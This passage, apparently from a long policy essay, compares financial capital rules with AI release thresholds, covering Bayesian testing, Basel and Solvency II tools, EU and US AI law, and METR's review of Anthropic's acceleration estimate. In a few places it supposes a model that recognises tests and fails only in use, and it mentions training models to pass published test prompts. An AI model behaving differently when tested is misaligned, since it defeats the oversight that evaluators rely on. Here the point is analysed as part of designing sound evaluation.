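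If the firm can guarantee the floor by holding bonds, the higher level is 100%. In the ten-year example, $100 million in bonds grows to $135 million, which is above the floor whatever anyone believes about shares. The firm can therefore satisfy even a very pessimistic regulator and stay in business. For an AI developer, the equivalent of holding only bonds is not releasing the model, which earns nothing.

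### Disagreements that testing can settle, and those it can't

In the release rule, the regulator's belief enters through the prior. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the allowed doubt is 5%, and each party's prior is a Beta(1, b) distribution. Under this prior, the probability that the harm rate exceeds τ is (1 − τ)^b before testing and

(1 − τ)^(b + n)

after n clean tests. The number b therefore works like a stock of clean tests that somebody has already seen. A firm with a b of 2,000 starts with a doubt of 13.5%, while a regulator with a b of 1, which is the flat prior, starts with 99.9%. Each needs b + n to reach 2,995, so the firm is satisfied after 995 clean tests and the regulator after 2,994.

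The parties start very far apart, but the firm can end the dispute by running another 1,999 tests, without persuading the regulator of anything. If one test fails, the totals rise to about 2,740 for the firm and 4,740 for the regulator, and the difference between them stays the same. R binds here in a limited sense, because it makes the firm test longer before doing what the firm already wanted to do.

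Now suppose the regulator also assigns a 2% probability to the model passing every test and failing in use, for instance because it recognises tests. The regulator splits the remaining 98% equally between a harm rate of zero and a harm rate of 2 in 1,000 that shows up in tests as often as in use.

| Clean tests | Doubt from failures that tests can reveal | Doubt from failures that tests can't reveal | Total |
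|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 3.5% | 15.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

If the allowed doubt is 1%, no number of clean tests is enough, because clean tests raise the probability of a hidden failure from 2% to 3.9%. A model with a hidden failure passes every test, so clean results make a visibly faulty model less likely and a hidden failure more likely. The regulator has updated its belief correctly, but the firm may consider hidden failures too improbable to mention, and will think the regulator is ignoring a million good results.

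Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give the general condition in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which studies an AI system that weighs several theories of the world and blocks actions that might cause harm. As independent observations accumulate, the true theory eventually dominates, provided that it had some prior probability and that its rivals make different predictions. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. This divergence measures how much the predictions differ, so it is zero when they are the same, and the odds then stay where they started.

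Their example is close to the regulator's problem. In one theory, a variable shows whether harm has occurred, and in the other, it shows whether somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, every observation fits both theories equally well, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

To lower the probability it assigns to a hidden failure from 3.9% to 1%, the regulator needs evidence that is about four times as likely if the model is sound as if it has a hidden failure. Suppose the developer has a check that finds hidden failures 80% of the time and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound models. A model with a hidden failure then passes 20% of the time, and a sound model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the regulator's probability of a hidden failure falls to 0.9%, lower than a million ordinary tests could bring it, and the regulator can approve the release.

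The parties may then disagree about the check. If the regulator thinks the check finds only 40% of hidden failures, its doubt after a pass is 2.6%. Disagreeing about the detection rate is still progress, because they can measure it. The developer could plant hidden failures in copies of the model and have a separate team look for them, although planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones.

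### Information and error

None of this shows that R should prevail. A common argument against R is that the firm knows its own model better, but a regulator may know about incidents at several companies or have intelligence about people who want to misuse the model.

If the disagreement comes from different information, neither belief should prevail. Suppose both parties start with even odds that a model is unsafe. The firm's private tests cut the odds by a factor of 20, so the firm ends at 4.8%. The regulator's private incident reports raise the odds by a factor of five, so the regulator ends at 83%. If the two sets of evidence are independent, someone who had seen both would have odds of 1/20 × 5, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. With an allowed doubt of 5%, the regulator is right to refuse release, but its 83% is much further from the pooled figure than the firm's 4.8%. It is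 better to make each party show the other its evidence, so that any remaining disagreement is about priors.

The best argument for R at this point concerns the cost of error, and it works even if the regulator is probably wrong. Suppose that with the same evidence the firm puts the doubt at 1% and the regulator puts it at 20%. An observer who gives the regulator's belief a weight of w has a doubt of

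0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w.

An allowed doubt of 5% is appropriate if an unsafe release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay. At that level, this observer should refuse the release once w is above 21%. The observer can therefore side with the regulator even while thinking the firm is nearly four times as likely to be right. The same arithmetic has the awkward consequence that a critic with almost no credibility can block any release if the possible harm is large enough.

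The weights therefore need some justification, which past forecasts can provide. Suppose the firm predicted that its previous model would act unacceptably in 1 in 100,000 uses, the regulator predicted 1 in 10,000, and reviewers then found six unacceptable actions in 100,000 uses. That result is 123 times as likely under the regulator's forecast as under the firm's. Like scoring rules, this comparison works only for failures that happen often enough for reviewers to count them.

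Regulators can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Dávila and Walther (2022), in *Prudential Policy with Distorted Beliefs*, consider a government that limits how much investors may borrow. If private parties judge the risks correctly and the government is too pessimistic about what lenders will get back, it imposes a limit where none is needed. If the government shares a mistaken optimism with everyone else, it sees nothing to correct. Calculating the limit with R then offers no protection, because R and F are the same. An AI regulator that hires most of its staff from developers, or relies on them to explain what the tests mean, similarly risks sharing their mistaken optimism.

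### Optimism

Dávila and Walther show that when there is good reason to think a firm is too optimistic, whether the regulator should tighten its rule depends on which rule it has and on who is optimistic.

In their model, investors finance a project partly with their own money and partly with debt. In the numerical examples, investors value a dollar received next year at 90 cents today, and lenders, who are more patient, value it at 95 cents. If both think the debt has a 90% chance of being repaid in full, each extra dollar of promised repayment raises 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 cents from lenders and costs investors 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 cents. The table shows what happens when one side or both put the chance at 98%. It leaves out the cost of more frequent defaults, which would reduce the gain in every row.

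| Who is optimistic | Raised from lenders | Cost to investors | Gain from borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85.5 cents | 81.0 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Investors | 85.5 cents | 88.2 cents | −2.7 cents |
| Lenders | 93.1 cents | 81.0 cents | 12.1 cents |
| Both | 93.1 cents | 88.2 cents | 4.9 cents |

Optimistic investors expect to repay more often, so debt looks expensive to them and they use more of their own money. They also invest too much, but a cap on borrowing does little to stop that, because they no longer want to borrow. Dávila and Walther find that a cap helps in this case only if the debt does enough damage to the rest of the economy. If lenders are optimistic, or both sides are, the government should tighten the cap. A government that sees only an investment boom can't be sure which case it is in.

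*Prudential Policy in an Exuberant World* (Walther, 2020), an earlier paper, reaches a related result for a bank that the government would rescue. Capital requirements normally make such a bank more careful because more of its own money is at stake. They have less effect on an optimistic bank because it hardly expects to fail.

Any rule that deters an AI developer by making it pay for harm also depends on F. Suppose a catastrophic failure would do $1 billion of damage. The regulator puts its probability at 1%, and the developer sincerely puts it at 1 in 10,000. If the developer must pay for the damage, it expects to pay $100,000, while the regulator expects damage of $10 million. To make the developer as careful as if it shared the regulator's belief, the penalty would have to be 100 times the damage, or $100 billion, which no court could collect from most developers.

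The factor of 100 is the ratio η from Bäuerle and Chen's theorem. Their firm acts as though somebody paid it λη in each state where it reaches the floor. The firm weights that payment by F, and since F × η = R, the effect is the same as a payment of λ weighted by R. The ratio has no finite value if the firm considers a failure impossible and the regulator doesn't. Bäuerle and Chen rule this out by assuming that both parties assign a nonzero probability to every value on the list. A developer who is certain that its model has no hidden failures would ignore a penalty of any size. A limit calculated with R would still stop the release, because it doesn't depend on the developer's belief.

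Dávila and Walther's cap limits debt per unit of investment but lets investors choose how much to invest, just as the release threshold lets the developer choose the number of uses. An over-optimistic developer that meets the threshold can still sell the model to ten times as many people as the regulator thinks wise. A regulator worried about optimism should therefore apply R to the expected number of failures, or to the probability of a large total loss, as well as to the harm rate.

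### Limits that must hold under every belief

A regulator that is not confident enough in any single belief R can impose a robust constraint, which requires the limit to hold under every belief in a stated set.

Bäuerle and Chen's Corollary 4.1 covers the case where every belief in the regulator's set is at least as favourable to shares as the firm's own. They conclude that the firm should keep the plan it would choose if the limit used F. Their proof shows that this plan satisfies the limit under every belief in the set, but not that it is the firm's best choice, and in general it won't be.

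Suppose the regulator's set contains a single belief, R, that gives the three market prices of risk probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. In the ten-year example, the firm's plan has only a 4.3% probability of missing the floor under R. The firm can therefore leave more states uninsured, and prefers to, until that probability reaches 5% under R, which is 5.7% under F. The conclusion holds if F is in the set, because the limit under F is then one of the requirements. Bäuerle and Chen extend the corollary to a limit on the average probability across the set, but this version can fail even when F is included, because the more favourable beliefs lower the average.

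A cautious regulator would want the set to include beliefs less favourable than the firm's. If the beliefs can be ranked from favourable to unfavourable, as in these examples, only the least favourable one matters, so choosing the set amounts to choosing that belief.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also uses, is a robust constraint that must hold for every prior consistent with the assessor's statements. In the earlier example, a regulator who was 80% sure of a rate below a tenth of the threshold needed about 17,300 clean tests. If it can add that it is 90% sure the rate is at or below the threshold, it needs about 9,000. Salako and Muhammad note that as the assessor specifies more of the prior, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer. The regulator can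 therefore loosen a robust constraint by justifying more of its beliefs.

If the set is too wide, nothing satisfies the constraint. Cohen (2018), in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks*, gives a striking example from finance. Suppose losses are at least $1 million and follow a Pareto distribution, so that the probability of a loss above x million is x^(−s) for some unknown s. VaR at the 1% level, in millions of dollars, is

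0.01^(−1/s).

The VaR is $10 million if s is 2, $100 million if s is 1, and $10 billion if s is 0.5. Cohen takes the highest VaR over all values of s, after subtracting a penalty that depends on how badly each s fits the data. If an s of 2 best fits 100 past losses, those losses are more than 10²⁷ times less likely under an s of 0.5. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so in the simplest version it subtracts about $64 million from the $10 billion VaR. Smaller values of s give even higher results, without limit, so the final figure is infinite however much data the bank has.

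The corresponding worst-case probability of a loss above a fixed amount doesn't have this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1. A VaR limit and a chance constraint are the same rule for a single belief, but they become different rules once a regulator takes a worst case with a penalty of this kind. An AI regulator who wants a robust rule should therefore state it as a probability.

Stating the limit as a probability doesn't guarantee that anything will pass. Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail that blocks an action if its probability of harm is too high under any plausible theory. In their simple game, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. A theory counted as plausible if its posterior probability was at least a fraction c of the combined posterior probability of that theory and all more probable ones.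 When c was close to zero, almost every theory counted as plausible and the guardrail blocked nearly all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. When c was close to one, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent died often.

At values of c in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. The mathematical guarantee requires c to be smaller than the prior probability of the true theory times the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 equally likely theories, as in the game, and a 5% chance of error, c has to be below about 1 in 20,000. Larger values often worked too, so the guarantee was pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit such excessive caution.

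Dávila and Walther instead admit only beliefs within a certain distance of the government's own, measured by relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A limit on this distance that looks tight for ordinary events can be very loose for rare catastrophes. If the regulator estimates the harm rate at 1 in 10,000, a distance of 0.0014 is enough to admit a rate ten times higher. For an event it considers 50% likely, the same distance admits probabilities only up to 52.6%.

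Cohen offers a way to tell when the result depends too much on the choice of set. If the worst belief lies well inside the set, the data have determined it, and moving the edge slightly makes no difference. But if it lies on the edge, the answer depends mainly on where the regulator put that edge. The regulator may have good reasons for its choice, but it should defend them openly and not present the result as a finding from the tests.

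For AI releases, it is more practical to ask what evidence would bring the doubt under each belief in the set below δ, and whether a developer could produce that evidence. For the 2% belief in a hidden failure, a developer could do so if someone can build a check that finds four out of five such failures. No developer could do so for a belief that the model will fail in a way that no check could ever reveal. Including that belief at 2%, with an allowed doubt of 1%, bans every model, however safe. A regulator might have grounds for a ban, but it would have to argue for one directly.

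## Legal and supervisory tools that give the regulator's estimate force

A regulator can use its own belief, R, to calculate a limit only if the law allows it to, and the regulator usually starts from an estimate supplied by the firm. Financial supervisors have four main ways to deal with that estimate: they can multiply it, limit how much a low estimate saves the firm, correct the result, or run their own models instead.

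### Four tools for banks and insurers

The multiplier is the simplest. Under the 1996 Basel rules, a bank with a steady VaR held three times that amount in capital. One justification for the number three supposes that a bank has measured the standard deviation of its losses correctly but has wrongly assumed a normal distribution. The bank then puts its 1% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations. For any symmetric distribution with a mean of zero, Chebyshev's inequality gives

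P(L > k standard deviations) ≤ 1/(2k²),

so the true 1% VaR is at most 7.07 standard deviations, about three times the bank's figure.

A multiplier scales the firm's own risk estimate without using what the supervisor knows about the particular bank. A bank that halves its reported VaR also halves its capital requirement, apart from any backtesting surcharge. If the chance of losing money on naked options is below 1%, their 99% VaR is zero, so multiplying it by three adds nothing to the requirement.

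The output floor limits how much a firm's own estimate of risk can lower its capital requirement. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 standard, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved internal models and once with the regulators' standardised methods. It must use the first figure or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher. If the standardised figure is $100 billion and the bank's own is $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion, and switching to a model that gave $50 billion would not reduce that requirement.

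The floor applies to the bank's total, so the bank can still use optimistic estimates for some of its assets. If the standardised figures are $50 billion for mortgages and $50 billion for everything else, the bank may report $20 billion for mortgages and $55 billion for the rest. The total of $75 billion is above the floor, although the mortgage estimate is less than half the standardised figure.

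Article 101 of the Solvency II directive (2009) requires European insurers to hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with a probability of 99.5%, which is a VaR rule with an α of 0.5%. If an insurer's internal model understates a risk and the insurer fails to fix the model in reasonable time, Article 37 lets the supervisor impose a capital add-on that raises the requirement to the 99.5% standard. For instance, if the model puts the required capital at €400 million and the supervisor calculates €500 million, the add-on is €100 million.

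The insurer may still believe its own model, but the rule uses the supervisor's figure instead. Of the four tools, the add-on comes closest to the limit that Bäuerle and Chen study, because the supervisor keeps the chance constraint and changes only the belief used in it. But the directive allows add-ons only in exceptional circumstances, and the supervisor must review each one at least once a year.

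A supervisory stress test replaces the firm's belief with the regulator's from the start. The Federal Reserve uses its own models to project what each large US bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The projected fall in the bank's capital ratio, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes its stress capital buffer. This buffer is at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets and is added to a 4.5% minimum capital requirement.

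Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, the Fed projects that its capital ratio would fall by 3 percentage points, and dividends add 0.5 points. The bank needs a ratio of 8%, or $80 billion of capital, before any surcharge for size. If the bank's own models project a fall of only 1.5 points, using them would reduce the buffer to its minimum and the requirement to $70 billion, but the Fed doesn't use the bank's models.

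In the stress test, though, Fed officials choose a recession and measure a bank's losses in it, without stating how probable that recession is. The test has no α, so it isn't a chance constraint, and R is a belief about what a given recession would do to a bank.

### The Federal Reserve's models in late 2026

The Fed long kept many details of its models confidential, partly because a bank that knew them could choose assets whose risks the models understate. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024. In a statement that appears in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they accused it of breaking the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, and of denying banks due process. They also argued that flawed and secret models made capital requirements needlessly volatile and credit more expensive.

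In late 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) published its stress test models for comment. It planned to run the 2026 test largely with the previous year's models while it reviewed the responses (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Board adopted the final changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell (2026). The Fed will now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models.

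According to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed will average each bank's two most recent stress-test results from 2028. Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks every year, and the larger loss will count, which is a robust constraint on a small scale. The Fed expects the changes to reduce year-to-year movements in capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level.

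Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If yearly results x₁, x₂, x₃ vary independently, the requirement would normally change by x₃ − x₂. With averaging it changes by

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2,

which is half as large on average. The drawback is that when the Fed's estimate of a bank's risk rises, only half of the increase reaches the requirement in the first year.

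Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official quoted by 鲍, would stop using the test to set capital requirements. He regards it as increasingly hollow and better suited to finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Every large bank passed in 2026, and the banks then paid out record amounts to shareholders. Banks hold extra capital in order to pass, so a high pass rate is poor evidence that the test is weak, and the number of failures doesn't measure the test's effect.

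### Who makes the estimate under AI law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to a written release rule. AI developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act (Stelling, Murray et al., *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). For each systemic risk, the code's safety chapter requires a developer to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, or to justify other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. The developer may add risk estimates, but must judge the risks acceptable before proceeding with a model.

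The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong, for example because the model's capabilities change, tests fail to reveal them, or users get around the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify an acceptable rate of harm, an allowed level of uncertainty or a size for the margin, so the developer sets these criteria as well as making the estimate.

The margin should partly reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, as in a backtest. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 underestimated one failure rate by a factor of 21. To cover an error that large, a regulator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have to require a forecast of at most 1 in 210,000. That is about the lowest rate the simulation could detect, so developers could not use the method for a much stricter threshold with the same margin.

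Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it doesn't have to accept the developer's judgement. Under Article 92, it may demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

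These powers could make R binding, but "serious and substantiated concern" has no numerical threshold. A developer can't calculate how many clean tests would remove such a concern, and the Commission doesn't have to allow every company the same amount of doubt.

California's SB 53 leaves the developer to estimate the risk. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against those thresholds and use outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and, when they release a new frontier model, publish a summary of their assessment. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, but sets no maximum probability.

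Stelling and colleagues report that the fine is at most $1 million per violation of the developer's own framework, and that nobody has settled what counts as a violation. If breaking the framework were worth $100 million to a company, even a guaranteed $1 million fine would hardly deter it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the Californian law closely. Developers must write, publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the law that most resembled a release threshold, but later amendments removed it.

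The Californian and New York laws are therefore only as strict as the frameworks companies write. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The scores cover frameworks written by 2025. A company may do more than its framework promises, but a regulator can only enforce what the framework says.

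Anterola and colleagues find that companies also often judge their thresholds with private tests, which outsiders struggle to check. They propose a common minimum threshold that any company could exceed, with a shared way of measuring it. Their proposal resembles the output floor, but it would need an oversight body with the power to audit and punish companies.

### METR's estimate, without legal force

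Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for the speed of AI progress. Speed of progress is not a harm rate, but a 2026 dispute about the threshold shows what can happen when an outsider with no legal power disagrees with a developer.

Anthropic meets the threshold if AI makes its models improve twice as fast as before. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects such a doubling but hasn't observed one.

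In the public version of a report dated 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, Anthropic said the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also called an overall factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

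In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July. Their estimates were therefore fairly close, and much of the dispute was about how to describe an estimate just below the threshold.

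METR also studied Anthropic's progress up to October, with staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. An index that combines many benchmarks gave a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

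The interval shows why a threshold needs an allowed doubt. If we treat the interval as a rough belief about the true factor, the probability that the factor is above two is between 40% and 55%, depending on the shape of the distribution. A rule based on the point estimate of 1.9 would treat the threshold as not met. A rule with an allowed doubt of 5% would treat it as met unless the point estimate was about 1.5 or lower. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be, so careful readers can disagree about whether the threshold has been met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence.

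On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The filing came five days after METR's publications, but this doesn't show that METR caused it, because Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. It may have known METR's views by then, since METR's staff had been inside the company for 11 weeks.

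Neither the outside estimate nor Anthropic's own determination directly affected what Anthropic could release. According to Zinner, meeting the policy's threshold leads to plans to record AI development more closely, strengthen security and test alignment more thoroughly. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to adopting alone.

METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic controlled which evidence readers could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, which are essential to a determination based on expectations. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on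 its judgement more than would be ideal.

An earlier arrangement gave the company even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. An evaluator can evidently disagree in public without legal protection, but only as long as the developer keeps giving it access.

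### Force without a published standard

The US government has shown that it can stop a release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic was able to restore on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode and calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

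The company had to withdraw models it would otherwise have kept available, but the government published no harm rate, loss limit or permitted level of uncertainty to justify this. So outsiders can't tell whether officials thought a disaster was likely, or very unlikely but too severe to risk, or whether new evidence changed the officials' minds before July. Other developers also can't use the case to work out what their own models would have to achieve.

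METR's assessment and the export controls therefore both failed as release rules. METR published an estimate and its uncertainty but couldn't require anything, while the Commerce Department could require a withdrawal without publishing an estimate. The Solvency II add-on provides both an estimate and the power to act on it, because the supervisor must calculate its own figure against a known standard and can then require the insurer to make up the difference.

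### What could carry over to AI

Each financial tool has a possible counterpart in AI, though existing law covers them unevenly.

| Financial tool | Possible AI counterpart | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Multiply the claimed harm rate by a fixed factor before comparing it with the threshold | The EU Code's safety margin, whose size the developer chooses |
| Output floor | Give no credit for a claimed rate below a set minimum | None in these AI laws |
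| Capital add-on | Allow fewer uses if the regulator's estimate is higher than the firm's | The Commission's power to require mitigations or restrict a model |
| Stress test | Have the regulator run its own tests and decide by the results | The Commission's power to evaluate models, without a numerical pass mark |

The multiplier would be the easiest to introduce. With a factor of 10, a claimed harm rate of 1 in 50,000 becomes 1 in 5,000, which fails a threshold of 1 in 10,000. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, the same factor would have correctly failed the category that the simulation underestimated 21-fold, but also every other category with a forecast above 1 in 100,000, including any whose true rate was acceptable. A developer that expects the multiplier can cancel it by claiming a rate ten times lower, unless the regulator can check the claim.

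The capital add-on is harder to copy for AI releases, because a bank or insurer can comply by holding more capital. If a supervisor wrongly demands another $1 billion, the bank still owns the $1 billion and loses only the extra cost of raising it, perhaps $50 million to $100 million a year. An AI developer whose release is wrongly refused loses the revenue and may lose its customers to a competitor. A regulator that might be mistaken will be more reluctant to refuse a release than to ask for more capital, so it may rarely act on R.

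A limit on the number of uses would make the decision less drastic. Suppose the regulator accepts an expected 100 failures a year. If the firm puts the harm rate at 1 in 100,000 and the regulator puts it at 1 in 10,000, the firm's estimate would allow 10 million uses a year and the regulator's would allow 1 million. The firm could start with 1 million and earn some revenue while reviewers collect evidence about which estimate is right. But if a single failure would be unacceptable, even a small release may carry too much risk.

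Critics object to the secrecy of stress tests, and the objection applies at least as strongly to AI. If a regulator publishes nothing, a developer can't tell whether the tests are sound or whether the regulator treats its competitors the same way. But developers can train their models to pass any test prompts the regulator publishes. A sensible compromise would be to publish the threshold, the allowed doubt and the scoring rules, but to draw new prompts for each evaluation and keep them secret until afterwards. The Fed has moved in this direction by opening its models and scenarios to comment, although opponents fear that banks will use the added information to look safer than they are.

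The regulator's tests can also be wrong, and its mistakes affect every firm at once. Suppose ten developers use independent tests that each have a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the regulator's test instead, and it also has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 10%. Developers' tests are far from independent, since they share methods and benchmarks, but the comparison is still a good reason to use the regulator's test alongside the firm's own test instead of in its place.

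Adding a test also means rejecting more safe models. If the firm's test and the regulator's each pass 10% of unsafe models and reject 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, requiring a model to pass both lets through only 1% of unsafe models but rejects 19% of safe ones.

The most serious objection is that the firm controls much of the evidence. A regulator can test a released model, but it learns about internal models, training and safeguards mainly from the developer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August report. An evaluator who tested only the public product would presumably have found the filters working and missed the gap.

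Legal powers to demand evidence are therefore at least as important as the power to refuse a release. The Commission has such powers under the AI Act. In the US, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence, including the full METR report. A regulator could read confidential forecasts without publishing them, much as bank supervisors read confidential trading data. This would meet Anthropic's concern about helping competitors, but the public would have to trust the regulator's account instead of METR's.

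### Insurance and liability

Liability for damage gives the developer an incentive to prevent it, without anyone having to block a release. But in the earlier example of a $1 billion catastrophe, the developer put its expected liability at only $100,000, a hundredth of the regulator's figure. The developer may also go bankrupt before paying.

A regulator could solve the second problem by requiring the developer to deposit $1 billion in advance and returning the money if nothing goes wrong. This is the nearest equivalent to a bank's capital, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. The developer would still expect to lose only $100,000 of the deposit, plus whatever it could have earned with the money in the meantime.

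Compulsory insurance goes further because the developer pays according to the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. If an insurer puts the probability at 0.5% a year, it has to charge at least $5 million a year, before its own costs and profit. The developer must pay this even if it believes the model is much safer, so it will release the model only if it expects to earn more than the premium. Insurance can also reward precautions that the developer considers not worth the money. A new safeguard that halves the insurer's estimate saves the developer $2.5 million a year in premiums, even though halving the risk is worth only $50,000 by the developer's own estimate.

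The insurer's belief, which may differ from R, is then the one that constrains the developer. Developers will choose the insurer that quotes the lowest price. Suppose ten insurers' estimates are centred on 0.5% but typically differ from it by a factor of two in either direction. The lowest of the ten will usually be below 0.2%, just as the luckiest of 20 models looks safer than it is. An experienced insurer would raise its price to allow for this, but insurers have little experience of AI catastrophes.

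Insurers also limit how much they will pay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operator of a large reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance, and a shared scheme among reactor operators raises the total available after an accident to about $16 billion. If an AI developer had $500 million of cover against a catastrophe that would do $10 billion of damage, its premium would reflect only the first 5% of the loss. For the other 95%, the developer's incentive would again depend on F and on how much money it had left. The larger the possible catastrophe, the less insurance can replace a limit that the regulator calculates with its own belief and enforces before release.
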